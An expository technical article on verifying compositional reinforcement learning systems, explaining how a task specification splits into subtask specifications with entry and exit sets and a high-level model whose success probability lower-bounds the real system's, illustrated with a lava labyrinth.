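# Splitting a task specification into subtask specifications for reinforcement learning subsystems that are trained and verified separately

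## The problem and the concepts it requires

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The result is a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation and is now almost always a neural network. Showing that a policy meets a stated requirement, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.95, is much harder than training it.

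Engineers have long divided complicated systems into components, given each component its own requirement, built and tested it separately, and then argued from the components that the whole system meets its requirement. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to learned policies. It splits a task specification, which is a requirement on the whole system, into subtask specifications, one for each subsystem. A subsystem is a separately learned policy with a limited job. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to policies that see only part of their surroundings. The usual alternative is a monolithic policy, a single network trained on the whole task.

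### A labyrinth with lava

The worked example in both papers is a labyrinth. A robot starts in the top left corner and must reach a goal in the bottom left. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it fails the task at once. The shortest route runs straight down through the lava rooms, but a longer route avoids them. The task specification is to reach the goal safely with probability at least 0.95.

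In the simplest version, a state is the robot's position and the direction it faces, which gives 1,600 states. The three actions are turn left, turn right and move forward. Each action has a 10% chance of slipping, in which case the robot takes one of the other two actions instead. A robot that faces lava and tries to turn away will therefore sometimes step into it, however well it has learned.

States, actions and slips together make up a Markov decision process. Formally, it consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

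Often the robot cannot observe its state. In another version of the labyrinth, it receives only a 140-by-140-pixel colour image of its immediate surroundings, and two different places may well look alike. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each one in each state. A policy may use the whole history of observations and actions, but the goal is still a set of true states, regardless of what the robot sees. A third version replaces the robot with a ball that rolls under small pushes. Its state is four real numbers that give its position and velocity, so nobody can list the states one by one.

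### The probability of reaching a target

Most of what follows concerns the probability that a policy, started in state s, reaches some target set of states. This probability can be defined with or without a time limit of T steps, and the two values can differ greatly. For example, a robot with a one-in-ten chance of getting through a sticky door on each attempt gets through eventually with probability 1, but within ten attempts with a probability of only about 0.65. Neary and colleagues give every subtask a time limit so that the whole system finishes in finite time, but their overall task specification has no time limit.

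Where P is known and the states are few, a short calculation gives both forms. Write xₖ(s) for the probability of reaching the target from s within k steps. It equals 1 whenever s is in the target. For every other state x₀(s) = 0, and

xₖ₊₁(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) xₖ(s′),

that is, the average over everything the policy may do and everywhere it may lead. Lava states keep the value 0 throughout. After T rounds the calculation yields the time-limited probability, and as the rounds continue the values climb towards the unlimited one. For 1,600 states this is trivial work. Reinforcement learning, though, normally starts from the assumption that P is unknown and that the learner can only run the system and watch.

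### Requirements and rewards

A task specification with an allowed failure probability δ is met if the policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. For the labyrinth, δ is 0.05, so a policy that succeeds with probability 0.96 or 0.999 passes, and one that succeeds with probability 0.94 fails. A reward is a number attached to each step, and the learning algorithm is designed to maximize the total, with no threshold at which the total is sufficient.

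Requirements are awkward to express as rewards. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a single number has to balance all the objectives, that several different rewards can encode the same task, and that the choice among them strongly affects whether training converges. An agent may also collect reward without completing the task. In the rolling-ball labyrinth, for example, Neary and colleagues found that the ball needed more frequent feedback than a single reward at the exit, so they penalised it at every step in proportion to its distance from the exit. A policy could then reduce its total penalty by rolling the ball into the lava, which ends the episode. They added a further penalty for touching lava to prevent this.

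For one particular reward the gap closes. Pay 1 when the robot first reaches the target, pay 0 at every other step, and end the episode on arrival. The total for one attempt is then 1 if the robot arrives within T steps and 0 if it does not. The expected value of a quantity that is only ever 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, hence

expected total reward from s = probability of reaching the target from s within T steps.

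Maximising the left side maximises the right. Lava needs no term of its own, because an episode that ends in lava pays nothing.

The equality requires an undiscounted sum of rewards, but most learning algorithms multiply a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. This discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose γ = 0.99, and compare a risky route that reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 to a safe route that always reaches it after 100 steps. Their discounted values are about 0.89 and 0.37, so the risky route scores higher even though the safe one is more likely to succeed. Changing the reward does not fix this in general. Jothimurugan proves that there is a four-state environment in which, for any discounted reward fixed in advance, some set of transition probabilities makes a reward-optimal policy less likely to reach the target than another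 policy would be.

Neary and colleagues train with γ = 0.99, so their training maximises the success probability only approximately. Their argument still holds, because they allow any reward and any algorithm as long as the finished policy passes a check against its specification, but it therefore relies on that check. Another of Jothimurugan's results also makes the check important. In finite environments with no time limit, no algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, a near-optimal policy for reaching a target after a number of samples that is independent of the unknown transition probabilities. A time limit removes that obstacle, because every attempt is decided after T steps.

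### Requirements with order and memory

Many tasks involve more than reaching a destination. Linear temporal logic is a notation for requirements on whole sequences of states, with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) illustrates it with a robot in an office building. In a simplified version of the example, the robot must visit the first office and then the second, staying out of the conference room on the way whenever that room is busy.

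The robot's position alone does not show whether it has finished, because reaching the second office counts only after a visit to the first. A finite automaton can keep track of this history. Here it needs four states: nothing visited yet, first office visited, done, and violated. At each step, a labelling function lists the simple facts that hold in the current environment state, such as "in the first office" or "conference room busy", and the automaton changes state based on these facts. Each pair of an environment state and an automaton state becomes one state of a larger Markov decision process, called the product. The robot meets the whole requirement by reaching any product state in which the automaton is in "done", so the time-ordered task is now a reachability task and everything above applies to it.

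A product with a four-state automaton would turn the labyrinth's 1,600 states into at most 6,400 pairs, which is manageable, but Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system. Requirements that never end, such as visiting both offices repeatedly forever, are also harder to handle. One construction that Jothimurugan reviews adds a final state to the product and gives the system a small chance of moving to it each time the automaton passes an accepting state, so that reaching the final state stands in for endless repetition. How small the chance must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Neary and colleagues remark that temporal-logic specifications can be expressed as reachability in a product; this is easiest for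 tasks that finish.

### What "verified" can mean

The word covers at least three kinds of evidence in this literature, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest form of verification is testing on samples, which means running the policy many times and counting the successes. Neary and colleagues run each trained subsystem of the discrete labyrinth 300 times and use the fraction of runs that succeed, but they concede that this gives "only rough estimates" of the lower bound they need. For example, a policy whose true success probability is 0.93 would still score 0.95 or better in about one in ten batches of 300 runs.

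A statistical bound is a more careful claim based on the same runs. It says that the true success probability is above some number, with a stated confidence. Suppose that all 300 runs succeed. A policy with a true success probability of 0.99 would succeed in all 300 only about 5% of the time, so the runs support the claim "at least 0.99" with 95% confidence. The claim applies only to the conditions of the runs, including how the tester chose the starting states, and it could still be wrong if the sampled runs happened to be unrepresentative.

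A proof covers every case that a model of the system contains. The classical technique is model checking, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as exploring all possible executions of a discrete model and either confirming the specification or returning a counterexample. Searching for counterexamples without covering all cases is called falsification. It is good at finding bugs, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the system meets its specification. A proof can also establish a probability, as the calculation of xₖ(s) above does if P is right. If the model is wrong about the real system, the proof establishes the result only for the model.

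Neary and colleagues prove a theorem for inferring a system's probability of success from those of its subsystems. They estimate the subsystem probabilities from test runs, so their conclusion about a given labyrinth is no more reliable than the tests.

### Why a monolithic policy is hard to check

A monolithic policy is easy to test by starting it in the top left corner 300 times and counting how often it succeeds. Difficulties arise when it succeeds too rarely, or when someone wants a proof rather than test results.

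Many learning algorithms output only the policy and an estimate of its expected reward, which is why Neary and colleagues call monolithic policies "opaque for verification purposes". If a policy must cross several rooms with a success rate of 0.95 but achieves only 0.90, engineers cannot tell from that figure alone which rooms account for the shortfall. Retraining may change the network's behaviour everywhere, including in rooms it already crossed well, so the earlier test results can no longer be relied on.

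Proving that a network is safe is hard even for a single decision. The proof must show that the network avoids a forbidden action for every input in some region, such as every sensor reading consistent with an obstacle straight ahead. This problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Such a proof also leaves out the environment. As Marzari and colleagues stress, a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because small errors accumulate.

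To prove a property of a long run, a verification tool has to follow a whole set of possible states forward in time, alternating between the network and the environment's dynamics. It cannot represent the set exactly, so it uses a larger one, and the excess grows with each step until the set overlaps an obstacle that no real trajectory would touch. Splitting the initial set into small pieces limits the excess but multiplies the number of cases. Jothimurugan reports experiments with a small autonomous racing car that steers by laser distance readings. One sharp right turn required 1,000 separate verification problems, which took about 12 hours each on average, and some problems in these experiments took more than 60 hours. When the car's controller received its exact position instead, the same kind of turn required 24 problems of under five minutes each. The difficulty of verification therefore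 depends on the sensors as well as the length of the task. The tools have improved since, but in 2026 Marzari and colleagues still describe formal verification of temporal-logic requirements as intractable for high-dimensional or long-horizon systems.

Jothimurugan's solution was to cut the track into segments and verify each of five kinds of segment separately, which covers every track that can be built from them. The labyrinth divides naturally into rooms, and each subsystem has one room to cross. A higher-level rule, the meta-policy, selects which subsystem runs next. The published example has twelve subsystems. The route through the lava uses four of them, and the detour uses five. On either route, the robot must leave each room in a state from which the next subsystem can take over.

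## Entry and exit conditions as the interface between subsystems

Neary and colleagues write a subsystem as a tuple c = (I, F, T, π). A run starts in any state in the entry set I and follows the learned policy π. It ends when it reaches a state in the exit set F, where the subtask counts as done, or after the time limit of T steps, whichever comes first.

The subtask specification adds one more item, the success bound p. Write σ(s) for the probability that the policy, started in state s, reaches F within T steps. The specification is then

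σ(s) ≥ p for every s in I.

Requiring a success probability from every entry state is stricter than requiring it on average. Suppose an entry set has four states, and the policy succeeds with probability 0.99 from three of them and 0.90 from the fourth. The average is about 0.97, but the policy fails a specification with p = 0.95. The engineers who train this subsystem do not know where the previous one will leave the robot, which might be the fourth state every time. A bound that holds from the worst entry state holds from all of them, so the engineers can train and test the subsystem without knowing anything about the previous policy.

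In the grid version of the labyrinth, the entry and exit sets are short lists of positions and facing directions. In the rolling-ball version, the ball must be within 0.5 metres of a chosen point and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second. Without the speed limit, a ball could arrive at the right place too fast for the next policy to stop it before it hits something. An entry set has to restrict every feature of the state that affects the next subsystem's chance of success, which often means more than position.

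### Fixing everything except the policy

Before any training, designers choose the entry conditions I, exit conditions F and time horizon T for each subsystem and leave its policy π unspecified. Neary and colleagues call such a subsystem partially instantiated. From a collection of partially instantiated subsystems, designers can already work out which routes exist and what minimum probability of success each subsystem on a route would need.

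The method does not find the entry and exit sets itself. They can come from existing engineering practice, a designer's judgement, or objects in the environment such as doorways. In the grid labyrinth, the compositional system met its task specification in fewer than two million training steps, while a monolithic policy with the same algorithm and network needed about thirty million. With the rolling ball, the compositional system needed 450,000 steps, and the monolithic policy had still not succeeded after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues say that the grid comparison is unfair because only the compositional system knows the entry and exit sets in advance. The differences in training steps therefore reflect the value of well-chosen sets at least as much as the merits of the training procedure.

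### When two subsystems fit together

A collection of subsystems is composable if, for every pair i and j,

either Fᵢ ⊆ Iⱼ or Fᵢ ∩ Iⱼ = ∅.

Each exit set lies either entirely inside or entirely outside each entry set.

Suppose two rooms, one above the other, are joined by a doorway one square wide. Subsystem A crosses the upper room and subsystem B crosses the lower one. A's exit set has two states, in the doorway facing down and in the doorway facing left, but B's entry set contains only the state facing down. A reaches its exit set with probability 0.97, and B succeeds from its entry state with probability 0.98, so both could meet demanding subtask specifications. If A finishes facing left in 40% of its successful runs, B cannot start in those runs, and the pair succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.6 × 0.98, or about 0.57. Multiplying only 0.97 by 0.98 would overestimate this probability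 as 0.95.

A's interface does not include the 40%. Retraining A could change that figure to 5% or 90% without affecting A's own success probability, so testing A against its subtask specification would not detect the change.

The designer can remove the left-facing state from A's exit set, so that A must learn to turn before it finishes, or add that state to B's entry set, so that B must learn to start from it. Adding a third subsystem that starts facing left does not help, because A's exit set would then partly overlap two entry sets. The designer could also give A two exits with a probability for each, but the interface here allows only one exit.

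An entry set must contain the exit sets that lead into it, but it may be much larger. A larger entry set makes a subsystem easier to connect to others but harder to train, because the success bound has to hold from every state in the set.

Neary and colleagues add three conditions about where the whole task begins and ends. Some subsystem must be able to start in the initial state. At least one subsystem must have the target set as its exit set. Every other exit set must either equal the target set or share no states with it. Otherwise, it could be unclear whether the whole task was complete when a subsystem finished.

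### Building the high-level model

Composable subsystems can be assembled into the high-level model, a small Markov decision process in which each action is a complete run of a subsystem. The first step is to group the environment's states. Two states belong to the same group if exactly the same subsystems may start in both, and if either both or neither are in the target set. In the labyrinth, the 1,600 states form a small number of groups, which correspond roughly to the doorways. If a room has two doors and the same subsystems may start at either, both doors belong to one group.

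The failure state groups together all the states, apart from the target states, in which no subsystem may start. This definition is slightly odd because it includes the floor in the middle of each room, which the robot crosses on every successful run. This causes no problems, since the model records where the robot is only when a subsystem finishes.

The actions available in a group of states are the subsystems that may start there. By construction, these actions are the same for every state in the group.

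Each subsystem needs a successor, which is the group that the robot is in after the subsystem succeeds. Composability makes the successor unique because it ensures that all exit states of a subsystem lie inside exactly the same entry sets, and therefore belong to the same group. In the two-room example above, A would have had two possible successors.

Finally, the transition probabilities are

- p, for moving from a group where the subsystem may start to its successor;
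- 1 − p, for moving from that group to the failure state;
- 0, for everything else.

No transition leads out of the failure state. Before training, the values of p are unknown and are left as symbols, so Neary and colleagues call the model a parametric Markov decision process. Later the values come from test runs or from a calculation that divides up the required success probability.

A simplified version of the labyrinth's top left corner shows the result. The route through the lava and the detour share no subsystems, so the robot must have at least two choices in the start state. The success bounds below are those Neary and colleagues report after one million training steps.

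| Group | Subsystem | Successor | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Cross the first room towards the lava | Upper door of the lava room | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Start | Leave the first room for the detour | Door to the detour | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Upper door of the lava room | Cross the lava room | Lower door of the lava room | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The chance of getting past the first lava room is 0.95 × 0.88, or about 0.84. The remaining subsystems on this route can only lower that figure, so with these policies the route through the lava can't be guaranteed to meet the task specification's requirement of 0.95. This calculation doesn't require running the whole system.

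The model uses a single number p for a success probability that actually varies with the entry state. Neary and colleagues accept this simplification because it keeps the model small enough to solve easily. They prove that the model's prediction is still a lower bound on the real system's success probability, provided every subsystem meets its specification.

### Running the system

The meta-policy assigns a probability to each available subsystem in each group, though in practice it usually picks one. It selects a subsystem at the initial state, and that subsystem's policy controls the robot until the robot reaches an exit state or runs out of time. If the robot reaches an exit state, the meta-policy selects again from the new group. If time runs out, the whole run stops and counts as a failure.

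In Neary and colleagues' proof, an image-based policy's observation history restarts each time a new subsystem takes over, so the policy cannot use anything the robot saw in an earlier room. If it could, its success probability would depend on the robot's route, and tests that start it directly in its entry states would not measure its success probability when it runs after other subsystems.

The meta-policy needs no observations of the environment. It only needs a record of which subsystem has just finished, because after a subsystem succeeds, the robot must be in that subsystem's successor group. The high-level model can therefore be fully observable even when the robot has only a small image of its surroundings and cannot tell one doorway from another.

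Stopping at the first timeout is strict, because a robot that runs out of time may still be in a valid entry state, perhaps the one it started from, and could try again. The high-level model does not include this possibility. Allowing retries would require the robot to know where it was after a failure, which the successor rule no longer provides.

### Where the idea comes from

Tony Hoare stated the basic rule for ordinary computer programs in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He described a piece of program by a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which then holds when it finishes. In modern notation, {P} A {Q} means that if P holds before A runs, Q holds afterwards. His rule for sequences is:

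if {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, then {P} A; B {R}.

Another of his rules allows the two middle conditions to differ, as long as A's postcondition implies B's precondition. If we treat each condition as the set of states in which it holds, this means A's exit set must be a subset of B's entry set. A programmer can then prove facts about A and B separately and combine them without examining the internals of either.

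Hoare's logic cannot express that a program achieves its postcondition 97% of the time. His 1969 rules also do not prove that a program finishes, because the postcondition applies only if it does. A subtask specification addresses the first limitation with a minimum success probability and the second with a time limit.

Thirty years later, Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, used a similar condition to control a physical machine. Their robot used a flat paddle and had to keep a thrown ping-pong ball in the air, bat it over a beam that divided the workspace, and bring it to rest on the paddle at a chosen spot. The robot could not carry the ball past the beam, so it had to release the ball and regain control of it on the other side.

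No single controller could do this from every starting state. Each controller had a goal and a domain of attraction, the set of states from which it would eventually bring the ball to that goal. Burridge and colleagues picture each controller as a funnel that carries every state in its domain down to its goal. If that goal lies in the domain of another controller, the first controller "prepares" the second. They started from the controller for the final goal, worked backwards along these links, and divided the state space into cells with one active controller in each. Without noise, a ball that starts in any of the domains moves from cell to cell until it reaches the final goal.

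Burridge and colleagues had no formula for the domains of attraction, so they used cautious estimates from experiments and simulation. Real juggling is noisy, and the ball still occasionally left the estimated regions. Their design copes well with this because it keeps no plan. If something knocks the ball into a different cell, that cell's controller takes over and the run continues, whereas the system of Neary and colleagues stops when a subsystem fails. However, the funnels come with neither a deadline nor a success probability, and the controllers were retuned versions of an existing juggling law. A learned policy has no known domain of attraction, so someone has to estimate its probability of success from each entry state.

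Neary and colleagues base the form of their definition on options, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999). An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. Sutton, Precup and Singh showed that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options is a decision process in which one choice can last many steps. Planning and learning algorithms can then choose among options much as they choose among single actions. One of the paper's examples was also a grid of rooms, with options for walking to a doorway.

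An option can stop anywhere, whether or not it has succeeded. Because options are meant to help maximise reward, the standard model of an option predicts the reward it will collect and the states in which it will end, both discounted by the time taken. It sets no minimum probability of reaching a particular place. Neary and colleagues replace the stopping rule with an exit set and a deadline, and require a minimum probability of reaching the exit set by that deadline. They also point out that later methods in hierarchical reinforcement learning usually learn the meta-policy and seldom build an explicit model of the upper level. Without that model, designers cannot check a required probability before running the whole system.

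*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies with Formal Guarantees*, by Delgrange, Avni, Lukina and colleagues, divides the work in a related way. It starts with a known map in which every location is a room with its own Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning produces policies for the rooms, and a separate procedure uses a logical formula over the map to construct a planner that selects a policy in each room. Here too, the designer has to supply the upper-level structure before training starts.

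### What the interface hides

The high-level model contains no information about a subsystem's network, training algorithm, reward or path across a room. When Neary and colleagues changed the robot's input from exact position to images, they replaced a small network of two 64-unit layers with a much larger image-processing one and kept the rest of the procedure the same. In the high-level model, only the success bounds changed. For example, the estimated success probability for the first lava room was 0.94 with images and 0.88 with exact position.

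Hiding the details also makes subsystems reusable. Neary and colleagues built four rolling-ball labyrinths from the same six rooms in different arrangements, each with a required success probability of 0.95. In the first labyrinth, they trained three subsystems for a total of 150,000 steps. In the second, they reused two of these and trained one more, and the success rate in test runs matched the high-level model's prediction. The fourth labyrinth needed only existing subsystems, and the model predicted, before any runs there, that their composition would meet the specification.

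Reusing the policies this way required changing their inputs, which are not part of the interface. The original policies received the ball's position relative to the start of the whole labyrinth. A policy trained on these coordinates would perform poorly in an identical room at another location, even if its entry set, exit set and success bound were correct for the original room. The new policies instead received the ball's position relative to the entry point of the current subtask. The success bounds also carry over only if the room behaves the same way in its new location. If the floor were more slippery, for example, the old test results would no longer apply.

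### Knowing when a subtask is finished

The interface also depends on a reliable signal that the robot has reached an exit state. When the robot can observe its exact state, it only has to check whether that state is in the exit set. A robot that sees only images may not know whether it has reached an exit. Neary and colleagues say that it must either recognise the exit from its observations or rely on an external device that detects its arrival, such as a doorway sensor in a real building. They assume that one of these exists and do not model its errors, including in the image experiment.

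If the completion signal comes too early, the next subsystem starts outside its entry set, where its success bound does not apply. If the signal never comes, the current policy keeps running and may carry the robot back out of the exit set. The subtask still counts as a success under the formal definition, because the robot entered the exit set in time, but the next subsystem never starts.

The detour has five subsystems and therefore four handovers. If the detector has an independent 1% chance of failing at each handover, it would cause about 4% of otherwise successful runs to fail, and the task specification allows only 5% of runs to fail for any reason. The detector therefore needs testing too, either as part of each subsystem or with its own error allowance.

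## When meeting every subtask specification guarantees the whole task

The detour around the lava uses five subsystems, and after one million training steps each has to meet a success bound of 0.99. Multiplying the five bounds in the high-level model gives 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, which is just enough for the task specification. But the high-level model is only a few groups of states joined by arrows, and the task specification is about a robot in a labyrinth with 1,600 states. A theorem by Neary and colleagues connects the bound in the high-level model to the robot's behavior in the labyrinth.

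### The theorem

Take a collection of composable subsystems and any meta-policy. As before, σᵢ(s) is subsystem i's probability of success from state s. If

σᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ for every subsystem i and every state s in Iᵢ,

then

P(the real system reaches the target set) ≥ P(the high-level model reaches its goal state),

with the same meta-policy on both sides. The left side is the probability that the task specification restricts, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how the environment behaves. The right side comes from a short calculation with the bounds pᵢ.

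The inequality holds for every meta-policy, so a designer can use standard planning algorithms to find the one with the highest success probability in the model. That meta-policy is guaranteed to succeed in the labyrinth with at least that probability.

The 2021 proof by Neary and colleagues covers policies that observe the exact state. The 2023 proof by Neary and colleagues also covers policies that observe only images, with an extra condition on what those policies may keep in memory.

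### A proof by counting the remaining runs

The shortest proof is an induction on the number of subsystem runs that remain. Let Vₙ(g) be the probability that the high-level model reaches its goal from group g with at most n more subsystem runs. Let Wₙ(s) be the same probability for the real system, started in environment state s. The claim is that

Wₙ(s) ≥ Vₙ(g) for every state s in g.

When n = 0, no more subsystems may run. Both probabilities are 1 if g is the goal and 0 if it is not, so the claim holds.

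Now suppose that the claim holds for some n, and take a group g other than the goal. In the model, the meta-policy picks subsystem i with probability μ(g, i). The subsystem succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the model then moves to its successor group, gᵢ. Failure contributes nothing, so

Vₙ₊₁(g) = Σᵢ μ(g, i) pᵢ Vₙ(gᵢ).

The real robot can finish in any of several exit states. Let qᵢ(s, s′) be the probability that subsystem i, started in s, finishes in exit state s′ within its time limit. Then

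Wₙ₊₁(s) = Σᵢ μ(g, i) Σₛ′ qᵢ(s, s′) Wₙ(s′).

Composability puts every exit state of subsystem i in the group gᵢ. By the claim for n, Wₙ(s′) is therefore at least Vₙ(gᵢ), whichever exit state the robot finishes in. What remains of the inner sum is the total of qᵢ(s, s′) over all exit states, which is σᵢ(s), and this is at least pᵢ. Hence

Wₙ₊₁(s) ≥ Σᵢ μ(g, i) σᵢ(s) Vₙ(gᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ μ(g, i) pᵢ Vₙ(gᵢ) = Vₙ₊₁(g).

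The claim therefore holds for every n. As n grows, both sides converge upwards to the probabilities of ever reaching the target, and the inequality still holds in the limit. Applying it to the initial state gives the theorem.

For the detour, we calculate the probability of success backward from the last room. From the door of that room, the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.99. From the door before that, it reaches the last room with probability at least 0.99, so it succeeds overall with probability at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.980. Going back three more steps gives a lower bound of about 0.951 at the start.

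The probabilities pᵢ can be multiplied even though the subtask successes may not be independent. Each policy influences where the next one starts, and so its chance of success, but each pᵢ is a lower bound on policy i's chance of success from every possible start.

### The published version of the proof

Neary and colleagues instead argue path by path, listing every sequence of groups and subsystems by which the model can reach its goal. The probabilities of these sequences add up to the model's success probability. For each sequence, they collect all the runs in the real environment that use the same subsystems in the same order, pass through the same groups at the handovers, and stay within every time limit.

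A lemma shows that each collection of runs is at least as probable as the matching sequence in the model. Its proof moves forward along the sequence. At each handover, the robot is in each state s of the current group with an unknown probability α(s). Neary and colleagues do not need to compute α, because the same bound applies in every state of the group. No run belongs to two collections, and every collected run ends in the target set, so adding up the probabilities of the collections gives the theorem.

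This version's definition of the collections needs a small repair. It ends a subsystem's turn when the robot first enters the successor group, but the running system ends the turn when the robot enters the exit set. These moments are the same if the exit set is the whole group. If the group is larger, the robot may pass through other states in the group before it reaches the exit set, and the collections omit those runs. The induction above ends every turn at the exit set, so the theorem holds in both cases.

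### Training and replacing one subsystem at a time

A subtask specification doesn't refer to any other subsystem's policy, so an engineer can train and test a subsystem by starting it in its own entry states, and finish before anyone has trained the subsystem that runs before it. The theorem guarantees that if every subsystem meets its specification, the whole system succeeds with at least the probability that the model gives.

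Any new policy that meets the old specification can replace the old policy, whatever its network or training method, and the guarantee for the whole task stays the same. If the new policy achieves a different bound, the designer puts that number into the high-level model and solves it again, without retesting the other subsystems. Raising a bound never lowers the guarantee, because every term in the formula for Vₙ₊₁ either grows with pᵢ or does not depend on it. For their fourth rolling-ball labyrinth, Neary and colleagues applied the theorem to a new high-level model with the old bounds and needed no new training.

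The theorem guarantees a minimum success rate for the whole system, but the actual rate can still fall when a subsystem is replaced. Suppose that subsystem B succeeds with probability 0.999 from entry state x and 0.95 from entry state y, so its bound is 0.95. Policy A runs before B, succeeds with probability 0.97 and always finishes at x. An engineer replaces A with a policy that succeeds with probability 0.98 but always finishes at y. The guaranteed rate rises from about 0.922 to 0.931, while the actual rate falls from about 0.969 to 0.931.

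| Version of A | Guaranteed success of the pair | Actual success of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Old, finishes at x | 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.922 | 0.97 × 0.999 ≈ 0.969 |
| New, finishes at y | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 |

The new version of A is better by its own specification, and the guarantee rises, but the pair now fails more than twice as often. This is fine for a designer who needs 0.92, but one who relies on the measured 0.969 has to measure again after every replacement.

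### Success from every entry state

Suppose that a subsystem succeeds with probability 1 from state x and 0.5 from state y, and the designer enters the average, 0.75, in the model. If the previous subsystem never fails but always finishes at y, the model predicts a success probability of 0.75, when the real probability is 0.5. The only safe bound is therefore the lower of the two probabilities, 0.5.

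The definitions in Neary and colleagues account for this by comparing p with the greatest lower bound of the success probability over the entry set. But their experiments start each test run in an entry state chosen uniformly at random, so the overall success rate estimates the average success probability over the entry states. For the subsystem above, this procedure would give about 0.75 no matter how many runs they made, so a sound test has to look for the worst entry state.

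Training can also aim at the worst case. In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) study policies that should work in any task made up of a sequence of known subtasks. They treat training as a game in which an adversary picks the sequence and the learner tries to do well on it. One of their two algorithms trains the subtask policies in parallel. The worst case in this game is over sequences of subtasks, whereas a bound for the high-level model has to cover every entry state, including any that the adversary's sequences never produced.

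An average success probability is enough when the previous policy cannot influence where the next one starts. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) build this condition into their model in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, an earlier version of their work on maps of rooms. When the robot leaves a room in a given direction, the environment draws its starting state in the next room from a fixed probability distribution. This distribution depends on the room being entered and the direction of entry, but not on the exact exit state. The previous policy therefore cannot make bad starting states more likely, and the planner can use the expected success probability over the distribution.

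The upper-level model has to be larger because the same policy in the same room has a different average for each direction of entry, so the planner has to remember which room the robot came from. In an example by Delgrange and colleagues, a room has four neighbours and one bad state, and the goal is the neighbour below. A robot that enters from the first neighbour has to leave to the left. When it comes back from there it has to leave to the right, and when it comes back from the right it can leave downwards. A planner that always chose the same exit could not follow this route. They prove that an optimal planner needs no memory beyond the previous room.

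### Exit sets inside entry sets

The induction uses the bound Wₙ(s′) ≥ Vₙ(gᵢ) for every exit state s′. If the next subsystem cannot start in one of those states, the real success probability there may be 0, and the bound is false. This happened in the two-room example, where the robot sometimes finished facing left.

A model racing car is a physical example of containment. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses each segment of a track as a separate case, with the car's heading starting at zero relative to the segment. If the controller receives the true state at every step, the car finishes each segment with a heading of zero relative to the next one. The controller can then drive any sequence of segments safely, including sequences that nobody has analysed as a whole.

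This depends on perfect perception. A car that estimates its position with a neural network may finish a segment slightly turned, and an analysis that covers only a starting heading of zero does not apply to the next segment. The designer must then include a range of headings in the entry set and show that the car finishes every segment with its heading in that range.

### No memory from earlier rooms

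The proof treats qᵢ(s, s′) as a function of the entry state s alone. A policy with memory of earlier observations can violate this assumption. Suppose a policy has learned to turn right at the second doorway it observes. In tests, it always starts with an empty memory and always succeeds. In the full system, the robot has already seen a doorway in the previous room. If that memory carries over, the policy turns right one doorway too early and may drive the robot into lava. The subsystem then fails every time, despite its tested bound of 1.

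Neary and colleagues exclude such cases by restarting the observation history at every handover. A recurrent network, which passes an internal state from one step to the next, must therefore be reset then. The 2021 version does not need this condition because its policies depend only on the environment's current state.

The environment can also retain effects of earlier subtasks that the model's state leaves out. Suppose one way of crossing the first room drains the robot's battery, and a robot with a low battery stalls in the second room. If the state leaves out the battery level, the second subsystem has two different chances of success from the same modeled entry state. Testing it alone with a full battery gives a bound that is too high. The designer has to add the battery level to the state and require a minimum level in both the first subsystem's exit set and the second one's entry set.

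### A correct signal at the exit

Suppose two subsystems each have a bound of 1, and the doorway sensor between them always fires one square too early. The model still predicts a success probability of 1, but the second subsystem always starts outside its entry set, so the real probability may be 0.

A designer can make the theorem cover such errors by counting the signal as part of the subtask, so that a run succeeds only if the robot reaches the exit set and the signal arrives at that moment. The success bound then accounts for the sensor's errors, and the proof works as before.

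### The same time limit in testing and in use

If a designer tests the robot at the sticky door without a time limit and enters p = 1, but the running system stops after ten attempts, the real success probability is about 0.65. Testing with a shorter limit than the running system uses is harmless, because extra time cannot lower the probability of reaching the exit set.

The inequality doesn't need time limits. The same proof works with the probability of ever reaching the exit set, as long as the running system never cuts a subsystem off. But without limits, a robot stuck in a corner has neither succeeded nor failed, and a tester has to decide when to stop waiting. With limits, every test has an outcome, and a route that uses each subsystem at most once finishes within the sum of their limits. The total time can exceed that sum if the meta-policy sends the robot back to a room it has already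 crossed.

The racing-car analysis handles time similarly. A car that does not reach the end of its segment in fewer than 30 steps moves to an error state. A car that arrives early keeps its position and heading until the next segment begins. This waiting exists only in the model, where it makes every segment last the same number of steps.

### An environment that has not changed

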